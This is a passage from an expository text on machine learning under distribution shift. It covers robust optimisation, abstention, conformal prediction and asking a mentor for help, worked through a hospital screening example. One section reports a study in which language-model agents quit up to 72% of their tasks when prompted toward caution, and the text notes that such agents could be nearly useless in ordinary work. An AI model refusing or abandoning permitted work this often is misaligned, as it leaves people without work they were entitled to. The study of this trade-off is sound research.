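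Raising the minority's share from 5% to 12.5% in the example gives a χ² divergence of about 0.12, so DRO over the two groups picks A if the radius r is below that value and B if it is above. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, show that for small r the worst-case loss equals the ordinary average plus √r times the standard deviation of the group losses. The worst-case loss is therefore 1.45 + 1.96√r for A and 2.05 + 0.22√r for B. A's grows faster with r because its losses differ far more between the groups.

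A different φ turns DRO into something familiar. Let φ(t) be 0 for any t from 0 to 1/α and infinite above that. The set then contains every reweighting in which no case counts for more than 1/α times its original weight. To make the average loss as large as possible, one gives this maximum weight to the cases with the largest losses until the total is used up, and no weight to the rest. The result is the average over the worst fraction α of losses. With 100 cases and α = 10%, it is the mean of the ten largest. (In finance, the same quantity is known as conditional value at risk.)

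This average limits the loss even for groups that nobody has identified, because a group that makes up at least a fraction α of the training population cannot have an average loss above the average of the worst fraction α. In the example, assuming that all patients in a group have the same loss, the worst 5% of losses average 10 under A and 3 under B. The two models tie when α is 40%, because each minority patient can then count up to 2.5 times, which raises the minority's share from 5% to 12.5%.

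However, with some divergences, including Kullback-Leibler, reweighting can't give positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability in the reference data, as *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out. A hospital whose training data include no children can't use a set defined by one of these divergences to prepare for child patients.

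Wasserstein sets allow new cases. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other by moving probability, where moving it further costs more. For classification, *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) sets the cost of moving probability from one case to another at

‖x − x′‖ + κ × (1 if y ≠ y′, otherwise 0).

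The first term is the distance between the inputs, and κ is a separate penalty for changing the outcome. A developer who worries mostly about unfamiliar patients would set κ high. Setting it low also prepares the model for familiar-looking patients with different outcomes, as in concept shift.

This method is the same as ERM when the radius is zero. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), when the radius is large enough, the set includes every distribution that puts all its probability on a single scenario, so only the worst scenario matters. With the costs from the screening example, the hospital would refer everyone regardless of its data.

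### Counting errors can cancel the robustness

Hu and colleagues found that when the loss is 1 for every error and 0 otherwise, the worst-case loss in DRO with divergence sets ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary average loss, except that classifiers whose worst-case loss has reached 1 tie. Because every case is either right or wrong, reweighting can raise the loss only by shifting weight from correct cases to incorrect ones, and a classifier that starts with more errors ends up with more weight on them. Minimising the worst case therefore leads back to the classifier that best fits the training distribution.

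The theorem covers only the count payoff, and its conclusion can fail when errors have unequal costs. Suppose one classifier misses the illness in 1% of patients and makes no other errors, while another never misses it but treats 12% of patients needlessly. As before, a missed illness costs 100 and needless treatment costs 10.

| | Misses 1% | Overtreats 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, all patients | 1% | 12% |
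| Error rate, worst 5% of cases | 20% | 100% |
| Average cost, all patients | 1 | 1.2 |
| Average cost, worst 5% of cases | 20 | 10 |

A developer who counts errors prefers the first classifier whether she uses ERM or guards against reweighting with DRO. If she counts costs, she prefers the first under ERM and the second under DRO. Counting errors therefore hides the value of guarding against reweighting, as it did in the screening example.

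Developers usually train on a smooth substitute for the error count, because the count is hard to minimise. Hu and colleagues prove that DRO on such a substitute amounts to ERM with a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers and not necessarily more robust. They propose letting only the proportions of groups change, so that DRO can't reweight each case separately. The user has to define the groups, for example by outcome or by the time and place of data collection, based on which cases are likely to become more or less common together in a future shift.

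### Methods that assume more about the shift

If the developer knows more about how P and Q differ, she can aim at Q directly instead of preparing for the worst. Importance weighting does this for covariate shift. It gives each training case the weight q(x)/p(x), the ratio of how common its inputs are in deployment to how common they are in training. The weighted average loss under P then equals the ordinary average under Q:

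Σ p(x) p(y|x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × ℓ = Σ q(x) p(y|x) × ℓ

The left side uses the training relation p(y|x) and the right side treats it as the deployment relation, so the method assumes the relation hasn't changed. It also assumes every kind of patient in deployment occurs in the training data, since otherwise p(x) would be zero for some patients. DRO with a divergence set uses weights of the same form, but it takes the worst weights in the set instead of estimating the actual ones.

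Suppose 20% of training patients and 60% of deployment patients are over 70. Each older patient then gets a weight of 3 and each younger one a weight of 0.5. The weighted estimate is correct on average, but it is less precise because it depends heavily on a few cases. With these weights, 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 500 unweighted ones, using the formula (Σw)²/Σw². The hospital can estimate the weights from the ages of its new patients without waiting for their outcomes.

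Label shift requires a different correction. An earlier example converted a risk of 43% into 18% using the local sepsis rate, which the doctor already knew. If she doesn't know it, she can estimate it from how often the tool raises an alert. Suppose the tool flags a share s of patients with sepsis and a share h of the others. If it flags a share a of all patients at the new hospital, the sepsis rate there is

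π = (a − h)/(s − h).

With s = 60% and h = 15%, the tool would flag about 18% of patients at a hospital where 7.1% have sepsis. If it flags 16% at the new hospital, the formula gives a sepsis rate of 2.2%. The doctor can then correct each score for the new rate, as Flores and colleagues do.

This correction assumes pure label shift, which means s and h are the same at the new hospital, and it can be sensitive to small departures from that assumption. If the new hospital's laboratory lowered h from 15% to 14%, the same 16% alert rate would imply a sepsis rate of 4.3%, nearly twice the estimate. With the costs used above, the right cut-off on the uncorrected score would be about 14%, but the doctor would set it at 25% and not treat the patients who scored between the two.

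Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses training data from several environments, such as different hospitals. It aims to find features for which the same prediction rule is best in every environment. Suppose a certain scanner is a strong sign of a hip fracture at one hospital and a weak sign at another, while a visible break in the bone means the same at both. A model trained to be invariant would ignore the scanner and rely on the break.

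The method works only if some such relation is stable and the training hospitals differ enough to expose the unstable ones. If they all used the scanner in the same way, the data would not show that it is unreliable. The invariant model is also at a disadvantage if the next hospital does use the scanner in that way, because it has discarded information that would have helped.

Spelda and Stritecky write in *Human Induction in Machine Learning* that invariant risk minimisation, unlike ERM, doesn't need P = Q. It allows a mixture of distributions but requires the underlying relation to stay the same across them, which limits how far the distribution can shift. They argue that this assumption is as open to Hume's charge of circularity as the one behind ERM, and recommend using Schurz's meta-induction to choose between such methods. Their recommendation is reasonable over many deployments but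 gives little guidance for the first few.

### When data can improve a robust decision

A decision maker who worries that future cases may differ from past ones could ignore the data and prepare for every possibility. In *Improving Robust Decisions with Data*, the economist Cheng (2026) asks when she can use data and be sure of doing at least as well. She faces a sequence of independent cases whose distributions may all differ, and she knows a set of possible processes that includes the true one. The benchmark is the decision with the highest worst-case expected payoff over the whole set. Data allow her to remove some processes from the set and decide again by the same criterion. Cheng counts this as an objective improvement if her expected payoff under the true process is never lower than the benchmark's and is sometimes higher.

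His main example concerns a film that Netflix can recommend aggressively or mildly. The aggressive recommendation has a payoff of 2 if a viewer likes the film and −1 if not, and the mild one has a payoff of 1/2 if the viewer likes it and 0 if not. Either every viewer likes the film with probability 1/3, or each viewer likes it with probability 3/5 or 1, and viewers may differ in which. In the worst case, where the probability is 1/3, the aggressive recommendation has an expected payoff of 0 and the mild one 1/6, so the benchmark is to recommend the film mildly.

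Suppose 1/3 is in fact the true probability, and 100 of 300 viewers like the film. A common way to use such data is maximum likelihood, which keeps only the processes that make the observed record most probable. For every three viewers, of whom one liked the film, the true process gives the record a probability of

1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.148.

But the set also includes a process in which the viewers who liked the film were exactly those with probability 1, and the others had probability 3/5. It gives

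1 × 2/5 × 2/5 = 0.16.

After 300 viewers, this false process makes the record about 2,200 times as probable as the true process does, and the ratio grows with more data. Maximum likelihood therefore rules out the true process. Netflix concludes that the probability is at least 3/5, recommends the film aggressively and gets 0 instead of 1/6. The method fails because a process that can vary from viewer to viewer can fit the noise in the record.

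Cheng instead keeps every process whose average probability over the sample is close to the observed frequency. By the law of large numbers, the true process will almost surely be among them once there is enough data. In this example, Netflix then recommends the film mildly if the probability is 1/3 and aggressively otherwise, so it never does worse than the benchmark.

Cheng proves that keeping the true process is necessary for a guaranteed improvement. It is also sufficient, provided the revision narrows the set, in what he calls monotone decision problems. In these, the payoff of every option f has the form

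λ_f × g + c_f, with λ_f ≥ 0,

where g is a payoff function common to all the options. All options then have the same worst case. In unrestricted decision problems, no revision can guarantee an improvement unless the data in effect identify the true process.

Training for the worst case can lead to a worse decision, as a second choice about the film shows. Including it among the recommendations yields 1 if a viewer likes it and −1 if not, while removing it yields 0 if the viewer likes it and 1 if not. The benchmark is to remove it. If every viewer has a 3/5 probability of liking the film, the data correctly rule out 1/3, but future viewers might still have a probability of 1. Netflix therefore includes the film, because the worst-case expected payoff is now 1/5 for including it and 0 for removing it. The true expected payoff of including it is 1/5. Someone who assumed that future viewers would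 resemble past ones would have removed the film, for an expected payoff of 2/5. But she would also have removed it if all future viewers had a probability of 1, and then she would have received 0 instead of 1.

The choice between clearing a patient and referring him is monotone because a referral costs the same whether he is healthy or ill. Adding the option to treat him on the spot breaks monotonicity, since treating costs most when he is healthy and clearing costs most when he is ill. Cheng's guarantee therefore applies to a hospital that can only clear or refer patients, but not to one that must choose between clearing and treating them.

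The guarantee still depends on how much the hospital thinks patients can vary. In one of Cheng's models, case i has probability (1 − δ)θ + δψᵢ, where θ is common to all cases, ψᵢ can be anything from 0 to 1, and δ is known. With unlimited data and an observed frequency F, the probability for the next case can lie anywhere from F − δ to F + δ (within 0 and 1). Suppose 2% of a hospital's past low scorers were ill. If δ is one percentage point, clearing the next low scorer has an expected loss of at most 3, less than the 4 for a referral. If δ is three points, the expected loss from clearing could be 5, so the robust choice is to refer. The hospital can use past outcomes to narrow the uncertainty about θ, but not to determine δ.

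For smaller samples, Cheng gives a method that keeps the true process with a chosen probability, such as 95%, in the limit as the sample grows. The statistician calculates an ordinary confidence region as if the cases were i.i.d., then keeps every process whose average falls inside it.

### Choosing the size and shape of the set

Critics of DRO object that its protection depends on a set of shifts chosen by judgement. In the two-group example, the hospital chooses A if the set caps the minority share at 10%. If the share then rises to 30%, A costs 1.4 more per patient than B. If the set has no cap, the hospital chooses B, which costs 0.6 more per patient than A for as long as the share stays the same.

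Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, put this trade-off into a theorem. They prove upper bounds on how far a method's loss in deployment exceeds the lowest possible loss there. For ERM, the part due to the shift is

L × (distance from P to Q),

where L limits how fast the loss can change as the data change and the distance is Wasserstein's. For DRO with radius r, it is

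L × (distance from Q to the nearest distribution in the set) + a penalty that grows with r.

A larger radius brings the set closer to Q but increases the penalty. Both formulas are upper bounds, so the method with the smaller bound may not be the better one in a given case. But they fit the problem better than most earlier guarantees, which required the radius to shrink towards zero as the data accumulate. A set that shrinks this way protects against sampling error but offers little protection against a lasting shift.

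Li and colleagues accept that reliable learning is generally impossible under arbitrary, unknown shifts, so they compare DRO with robust satisficing for a developer who has partial information. In robust satisficing, the developer sets an acceptable level of loss and looks for the decision whose loss rises most slowly above that level as the distribution moves away from the training data. If she knows the size of the shift but not its direction, their analysis favours DRO, because she can use the size as the radius. If she knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size, robust satisficing can have the better guarantee.

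Other researchers try to learn the set from data. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) criticises the usual practice of centring the set on historical data and using the same radius in every situation. It proposes a radius that grows when the forecast is unreliable or when the decision is sensitive to errors, and shrinks when extra caution would achieve little.

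The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that a badly shaped set may need a large radius to include the true distribution, and will then include many implausible ones too. To find a forecast's errors, they calculate, for each held-out case, the model's predicted probability of an outcome no higher than the one that occurred. If the model is right, about 10% of these probabilities should be above 0.9. If 30% are, the model underestimates the probability of high outcomes, and the method shifts the whole set toward higher outcomes. The hospital can then use a smaller radius, because the set no longer has to be large enough to cover that error.

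This answers part of the objection, since the developer no longer has to guess the shape. But the guarantee assumes that the held-out cases are independent draws from the population she wants to make decisions about. If they come from last year's patients and this year's are different, the calibration may be misleading.

Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, is more cautious about what calibration achieves. He shows that the set can be centred on any forecast, as long as it includes the true distribution with high enough probability. Learning the set can make the stated upper limit on cost more reliable, but in his experiments it didn't consistently produce smaller sets or better decisions. A hospital may therefore get a more reliable estimate of its worst case and still make the same choice.

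### Robustness does not set the price of errors

A method that guards against distribution shift can still choose the more harmful model if its loss function misstates the costs of errors. Suppose one classifier makes errors on 4% of patients in every group, all of them missed illnesses, while another makes errors on 10% in every group, all of them needless treatments. A developer who minimises the error rate in the worst group picks the first. But if a missed illness costs 100 and a needless treatment costs 10, the first classifier has an expected cost of 4 per patient and the second has an expected cost of 1, whatever the mix of groups.

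She can and should put the right costs into ℓ when using DRO, but the right costs alone don't protect against shift. In the two-group example, A would still do badly if the minority grew, even if the losses already included the full cost of each error.

The two problems are easy to confuse because, for a fixed classifier, illness rates and error costs affect the total cost in the same way. They differ when the developer has to learn the classifier from a sample. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) applied a known lower limit on the loss of any cost-sensitive method to label shift. The limit fell as the training classes became more unequal, even though having fewer examples of the rare class makes the problem harder. Raising the cost of a missed sepsis case doesn't give a hospital with 20 cases any more examples to learn from.

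Li and colleagues study both problems in one application. A firm orders stock for several locations before it knows the demand. It can later move stock between them or place emergency orders at a higher price. Shortages are costly, so the firm worries about an increase in demand, but it may misjudge the size of the increase. Robust methods lead it to hold more stock in advance. When early orders are cheap and the firm has greatly underestimated the increase, robust satisficing has a lower total cost than DRO. This advantage shrinks as early orders become more expensive, and DRO does better when the firm has overestimated the increase. The better method therefore depends on the costs of ordering too much and too little, as well as on the shift.

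### Whether robust training dominates ERM

The two-group example shows that neither DRO nor ERM dominates the other. DRO's model B does worse than ERM's model A when the minority is below 12.5% of patients, and better when it is above. The range below 12.5% includes the unchanged distribution and any shift that makes the minority smaller, so DRO can do worse than ERM even when the distribution changes.

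More generally, if ERM finds the one best rule for the training distribution, a robust method that picks any other rule has a higher loss when P = Q. A robust method that always picks the same rule as ERM offers no extra protection.

With limited data, ERM may not find the best rule even if the distribution doesn't change. Bennouna and Van Parys (2021), in *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*, cite a proof by Henry Lam that, under mild conditions, ERM comes closest to the lowest possible loss as the amount of i.i.d. data grows. But they note that it tends to overfit smaller samples, and a robust method can then do better without any shift. Their own results are for cost estimates that must rarely be too low. Even with P = Q, the best method for this purpose depends on how quickly the chance of an underestimate has to fall as data accumulate. It is classical worst-case optimisation for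 the strictest requirement, a form of DRO for a weaker one, and a penalty on the variance of losses for the weakest.

The choice between A and B depends on the probability of a shift and the losses. If the minority share will either stay at 5% or rise to 30%, B has the lower expected loss when the rise has a probability above 30%. If every error in the minority group did twice as much harm, making the loss there 20 for A and 6 for B, B would have the lower expected loss when that probability is above about 7%.

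## Abstaining and asking for help when shift is suspected

A model trained for the worst case still makes a prediction for every patient. A hospital with specialists can instead use the model for some patients and refer the rest. The usual rule for deciding which patients to refer comes from C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper underlies much of the later theory, according to *Know When to Abstain* (2025).

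Chow's rule is to abstain whenever the best prediction has a higher expected cost than abstaining. In the screening example, if p is the probability that a patient is ill, clearing him costs 100p on average, treating him costs 10(1 − p), and referring him costs 4. Referral is therefore cheaper than clearing when

100p > 4, or p > 4%,

and cheaper than treating when

10(1 − p) > 4, or p < 60%.

The hospital should clear patients below 4%, treat those above 60% and refer everyone in between. If a referral cost 8, it should refer only patients between 8% and 20%. If a referral cost more than about 9.1, it should refer no one, because either clearing or treating would cost less at every value of p.

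### Scores that stay confident after a shift

The hospital doesn't know p, so it uses the model's score, which comes from the training distribution. Suppose a shift multiplies every patient's odds of illness by 11, as when the rate among low scorers rises from 1% to 10%. A true risk of 4% now corresponds to a score of about 0.4%, and a true risk of 60% to a score of about 12%. The hospital should therefore refer patients who score between 0.4% and 12%. If it assumes stationarity and trusts the scores, it will apply Chow's rule to the wrong probabilities and keep referring those who score between 4% and 60%. It will clear patients who score 1%, at an expected cost of 10 each, when referring them would cost 4.

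In experiments with image classifiers, abstention also became less reliable as the data shifted. A selective classifier abstains when its confidence score is below a threshold. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes tests on increasingly corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. As the shifts became more severe, abstention no longer separated easy cases from hard ones, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". According to *Know When to Abstain*, most research on selective classification assumes that test data follow the training distribution.

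*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that ordinary recalibration seldom improves a selective classifier, because it rescales the confidence scores without changing their order. The paper's measure fixes the share of cases the classifier must answer, so only the order matters. A hospital that applies Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities near 4% and 60%, and recalibrating to the local illness rate can help with that.

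Language models' confidence scores are also easy to misread. Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarises tests of 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models tuned for chat, the probability of the chosen answer was a poor estimate of how often that answer was right. But answers with higher probabilities were right more often, so a user could rank answers by confidence but not apply a cut-off of 4% directly.

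### Checking the new cases first

One alternative to trusting the scores is to test whether the new cases look like the old ones. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives training cases with outcomes and deployment cases without them. It either rejects, or accepts and supplies a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

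- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its classifier makes errors on at most a share ε of deployment cases.
- **Completeness:** if the inputs have the same distribution in training and deployment, the learner accepts.

One of their algorithms compares the training and deployment samples by the averages of the inputs, their squares and their products, up to some degree, and rejects if these averages differ too much. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if these averages match, its average hardly changes between the samples. A close fit in training therefore stays close in deployment.

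Soundness requires no assumption about how the inputs have changed, but it does require a link between old and new outcomes. In the simplest version, a single rule f from a known class C gives the right answer for every case in both distributions. If no rule does, the guarantee depends on

λ = min over f in C of [err_P(f) + err_Q(f)],

where err_P and err_Q are error rates in training and deployment. The classifier's error is then at most a constant times λ, plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid a term of order λ. If all cats become "dogs" overnight, and all dogs "cats", any classifier's two error rates add up to 1. The guarantee is then empty. Yet completeness still obliges the learner to accept, since the pictures haven't changed.

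The algorithms also need training data with a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, and for some classes of rule their running time must grow exponentially with the number of input variables. Because completeness guarantees acceptance only when the input distribution hasn't changed, a learner may reject a harmless shift. Even when it accepts, the hospital has to translate errors into costs. If every error might be a missed illness, an error rate of ε could cost 100ε per patient, so the classifier is guaranteed to cost no more than referring everyone only if ε is at most 4%.

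A rejection in this framework applies to the whole deployment population, whereas in PQ learning, a related framework, the learner abstains on individual cases. It must make few errors on the deployment cases it answers and abstain on few cases of the kind it saw in training. That would suit a hospital that receives some unfamiliar patients among many familiar ones. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either structural assumptions or a willingness to abstain somewhere.

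### Disagreement as a bound on error

A hospital that already has a classifier h may want to know how badly it could do on new patients before their outcomes are available. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from how often h disagrees with some other classifier h′. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate of disagreement in deployment minus the rate in training:

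Δ(h, h′) = dis_Q(h, h′) − dis_P(h, h′).

If h′ were the true labelling y*, every disagreement would be an error by h, so

err_Q(h) = err_P(h) + Δ(h, y*).

Nobody knows y* for the new cases. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with h on the training cases and disagree with it on the new ones. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of y*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

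err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + Δ(h, critic) + √((n_P + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ)/(2n_P n_Q)),

where n_P and n_Q are the numbers of training and deployment cases in the calculation, and the first two terms on the right are measured on those cases.

Suppose h makes errors on 5% of training cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of training cases and 20% of new ones. With 10,000 training cases, 10,000 new cases and δ = 1%, the bound is 5% + 18% + 3.4%, or about 26%. The hospital has learned that a simple rule fits most of its old data and, if true, would mean the classifier is wrong about many new patients. But the 3.4% term alone takes up most of the 4% that the screening costs allow, so even a much better classifier would need a larger sample to justify clearing patients.

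The condition on the critic is the weak point. Apart from sampling error, it is equivalent to the bound, so the bound is only as credible as the claim that the true labels are no worse for h than the worst simple rule. Rosenfeld and Garg defend this claim by arguing that nobody chooses the true labels to make a particular classifier fail. In a footnote, they leave to philosophers Hume's question of when to trust an estimate that has always worked.

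The experiments covered 11 image datasets. For networks with ordinary training, the most cautious version of the bound held for every shift, and a tighter version held for 98.9% of them. Four earlier methods, which estimate the error rather than bound it, gave a figure at or above the true error only 12% to 30% of the time. However, the bounds were loose, differing from the true error by an average of 28 percentage points for the cautious version and 15 for the tighter one, compared with 7 to 11 for the earlier methods. The tighter version held for only 75% of shifts when training had deliberately hidden the differences between old and new inputs, because a critic then has few differences to use.

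### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of possible outcomes. The hospital takes, say, 99 patients with known outcomes whose data were not used in training, and scores each by how little probability the model gave to the true outcome. It uses the 95th smallest score as a cut-off. A new patient's set includes every outcome that would score no higher than the cut-off. If the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99, his score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the set contains the true outcome with at least 95% probability. If the set contains both "ill" and "healthy", that is a natural reason to refer him.

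This guarantee, known as coverage, doesn't account for the cost of errors. A method that always gives the set "healthy" can have high coverage and miss every ill patient. The hospital can avoid this by choosing a separate cut-off for each outcome, using only ill patients to set one and only healthy patients to set the other. On average, at most 5% of ill patients will then receive a set without "ill". This still holds under label shift, because the distribution of test results among ill patients doesn't change. Even if 10% of patients were ill, missed illnesses would cost at most 0.5 per patient. But the guarantee doesn't limit the number of referrals, and the hospital needs enough ill patients to set the cut-off.

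Another version handles covariate shift by applying importance weights to the earlier patients. An adaptive version widens the sets after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success, so that the long-run share of misses approaches the target for any sequence of data. However, it requires prompt data on outcomes, and many misses may occur close together just after a shift. Other methods control an expected loss instead of coverage, including a loss with unequal costs, but their standard guarantees again assume exchangeability.

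Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested abstention on small language models that choose from a list of options. Their ten shifted test sets included unfamiliar topics, different frequencies of the right answers, and questions with the correct option removed. The goal was an error rate of at most 10% among the questions a model answered. They trained a score to predict errors and chose its threshold with a statistical test on separate data. Models that used this score exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. With the same procedure applied to the model's highest probability, they exceeded it in 5 to 15, and with conformal sets in 9 to 14. (The conformal guarantee covers the sets and not the error rate among answered questions, so these failures don't contradict it.)

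Abstention reduced the failures without eliminating them, and Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts the designer has not seen. They left the distance between a new question and the reference data out of their score. Errors increased with distance under some shifts but not others, and the models confidently gave wrong answers to some questions that resembled the reference data. The study also counts all errors equally, but in screening, a 10% error rate would be far too high if most of the errors were missed illnesses.

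### Asking a mentor when errors are irreparable

Plaut argues that a system should recognise unfamiliar situations and then act cautiously, for instance by asking for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this idea for errors that nobody can undo. In each of T rounds, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he would do. The payoff μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet, so the probability of avoiding it altogether is the product

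μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The agent never observes these payoffs and learns only from the mentor. It should do almost as well as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds. The usual regret guarantees are too weak here because they require only the average loss per round to shrink, which permits any number of catastrophes if they become rare enough. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total regret to shrink to zero.

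Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help goes to zero, the probability of catastrophe approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows, even if the mentor is perfect. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and chooses the safe action in each one independently. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong half the time. With a million rounds and 10,000 questions, the construction has 100,000 sections, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 30%.

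In this construction, the inputs are i.i.d. and the payoffs never change. An agent that assumed stationarity would be correct but would still almost certainly fail in the long run. When an error is irreparable, the agent needs to know the safe action for an input before first encountering it, and a constant distribution does not provide that knowledge.

The positive theorem adds two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that an agent could learn if errors were recoverable, and similar inputs must call for similar actions:

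|μₜ(x, mentor's action at x) − μₜ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

An agent that can ask a mentor for help can also apply the mentor's past answers to similar inputs. For example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, she can probably ignore a similar spot of 3.1 mm. The agent mostly follows an algorithm that weights candidate policies by their past errors. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and whenever the mentor has not chosen the agent's proposed action for a similar input. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks both shrink to zero.

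The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help can shrink extremely slowly. If n numbers describe each input, the number of questions over T rounds grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, with one number the agent asks about 100,000 questions in a million rounds. With ten numbers, far fewer than a patient's record contains, it asks about 720,000, and the share would not fall to a tenth until around 10⁴² rounds.

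Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect what they face later. They concede that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large and that the algorithm needs a perfect measure of similarity. The theorems replace the assumption of an unchanging distribution of inputs with the weaker assumption that the mentor's answer to a given input doesn't change, so the inputs themselves can change a great deal.

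Without a mentor, an agent may still be able to fall back on a safe action. Plaut describes a theorem that he proved with Liaw in 2026, in which the agent tries cases close to what it knows and gradually moves outward. The agent's average regret shrinks to zero if rewards change smoothly with distance. But the theorem requires deployment cases to be i.i.d., so it covers a difference between training and deployment only if the deployment distribution stays fixed.

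### Agents that ask or quit

The experiments in Plaut's research agenda begin with CoinRun, a video game in which a player has to reach a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped past it and kept going to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, an earlier paper on the same game, reports that asking for help consistently improved performance.

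Two simple methods of deciding when to ask for help worked best: asking when the agent's highest action probability fell below a threshold, and asking with a fixed probability at each step. More elaborate detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Plaut suspects that the new position of a small yellow object is too subtle a change for them to detect. He also warns that asking with a fixed probability at each step works only because heading for the wall does no harm in CoinRun, so an agent that has achieved nothing for a while can still call the mentor. A model used in a hospital may already have done harm before it asks for help.

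*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The users' instructions were harmless but left out important details. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. When the prompt told the models to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information, safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by 0.03. When the prompt only mentioned that they could quit, safety rose by 0.17.

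| Model | Safety, baseline | Safety, told when to quit | Helpfulness, baseline | Helpfulness, told when to quit | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit almost three-quarters of its tasks and lost hardly any helpfulness, but its baseline helpfulness score was only about 1 out of 3, so it had little to lose. The tasks were also chosen because acting was risky. In ordinary work, an agent that quit so often might be nearly useless. Plaut acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of quitting from the effect of a prompt that emphasises safety. The experiment also tests caution about ambiguous instructions, which may not carry over to cases that look clear to the model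 but differ from its training data.

### When helpers are wrong or busy

The screening example assumed a specialist who is always right. If she instead misses one in five ill patients but makes no other errors, referral costs 4 + 20p, and the referral band shrinks from 4%–60% to 5%–20%. Patients with a risk above 20% should then receive treatment at once. After a shift to 10% illness among low scorers, referring them still costs less (6) than treating them (9) or clearing them (10).

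Helpers are less useful if they make the same mistakes as the model. Saeed and colleagues cite a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that small decision models and the larger language models meant to check them tend to fail on the same items. Plaut similarly argues that an AI system and the AI supervising it may both fail under the same shift. A doctor who examines the patient has information the model lacked, so her errors may overlap less with the model's.

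Shifts also tend to increase the need for help with many patients at once. Suppose a hospital has 50 low scorers a day but can refer only 20. After the shift, referring 20 and treating the other 30 costs 350 a day, compared with 500 for clearing everyone and 200 for referring everyone, so limited capacity halves the benefit of referral here. Plaut accepts that asking may become impractical when there are too many agents per supervisor, but replies that nobody should deploy high-stakes agents they can't at least partly supervise. He expects commercial pressure to lead some developers to deploy them anyway, so he also studies caution without a helper.

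### Shifts that leave little or no trace

Some shifts are hard to see in the inputs but appear in the model's outputs. Saeed and colleagues tested for shift by comparing the frequencies of predicted answers with reference frequencies. Where detectors based on confidence or on the inputs missed a change in how often each answer was the right one, this test caught it 95% to 99% of the time. The changes they tested were large. In the earlier sepsis example, a fall in the illness rate from 7.1% to 2.2% lowered the share of flagged patients only from about 18% to 16%. A hospital would need about 2,300 patients to have an 80% chance of noticing that difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

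If the inputs stay the same and only their relation to the outcome changes, the model's outputs stay the same. No test on unlabelled cases can then detect the shift, so the hospital has to find out what happened to some of the patients it would otherwise have cleared. It could refer one of its 50 low scorers at random each day, which would cost an extra 3 a day while nothing has changed. Forty days after a shift, it would have 40 new records, enough to detect a rise from 1% to 10% about 92% of the time. But clearing the other patients during those 40 days would have cost about 11,800 more than referring them. Referring ten a day would cost an extra 30 a day, produce the same number of records in four days and reduce that loss to 960. The total cost would be lower than with one referral a day if the shift came within about 400 days. If no shift ever comes, the hospital loses a little by checking,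 so random checks don't dominate relying on the model.

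## Controlled experiments on ordinary and robust training

The earlier comparison of ERM with robust training used invented losses. To measure the difference on real data, researchers train several methods on the same cases and test them on cases from another distribution. They usually report either average accuracy over all test cases or accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

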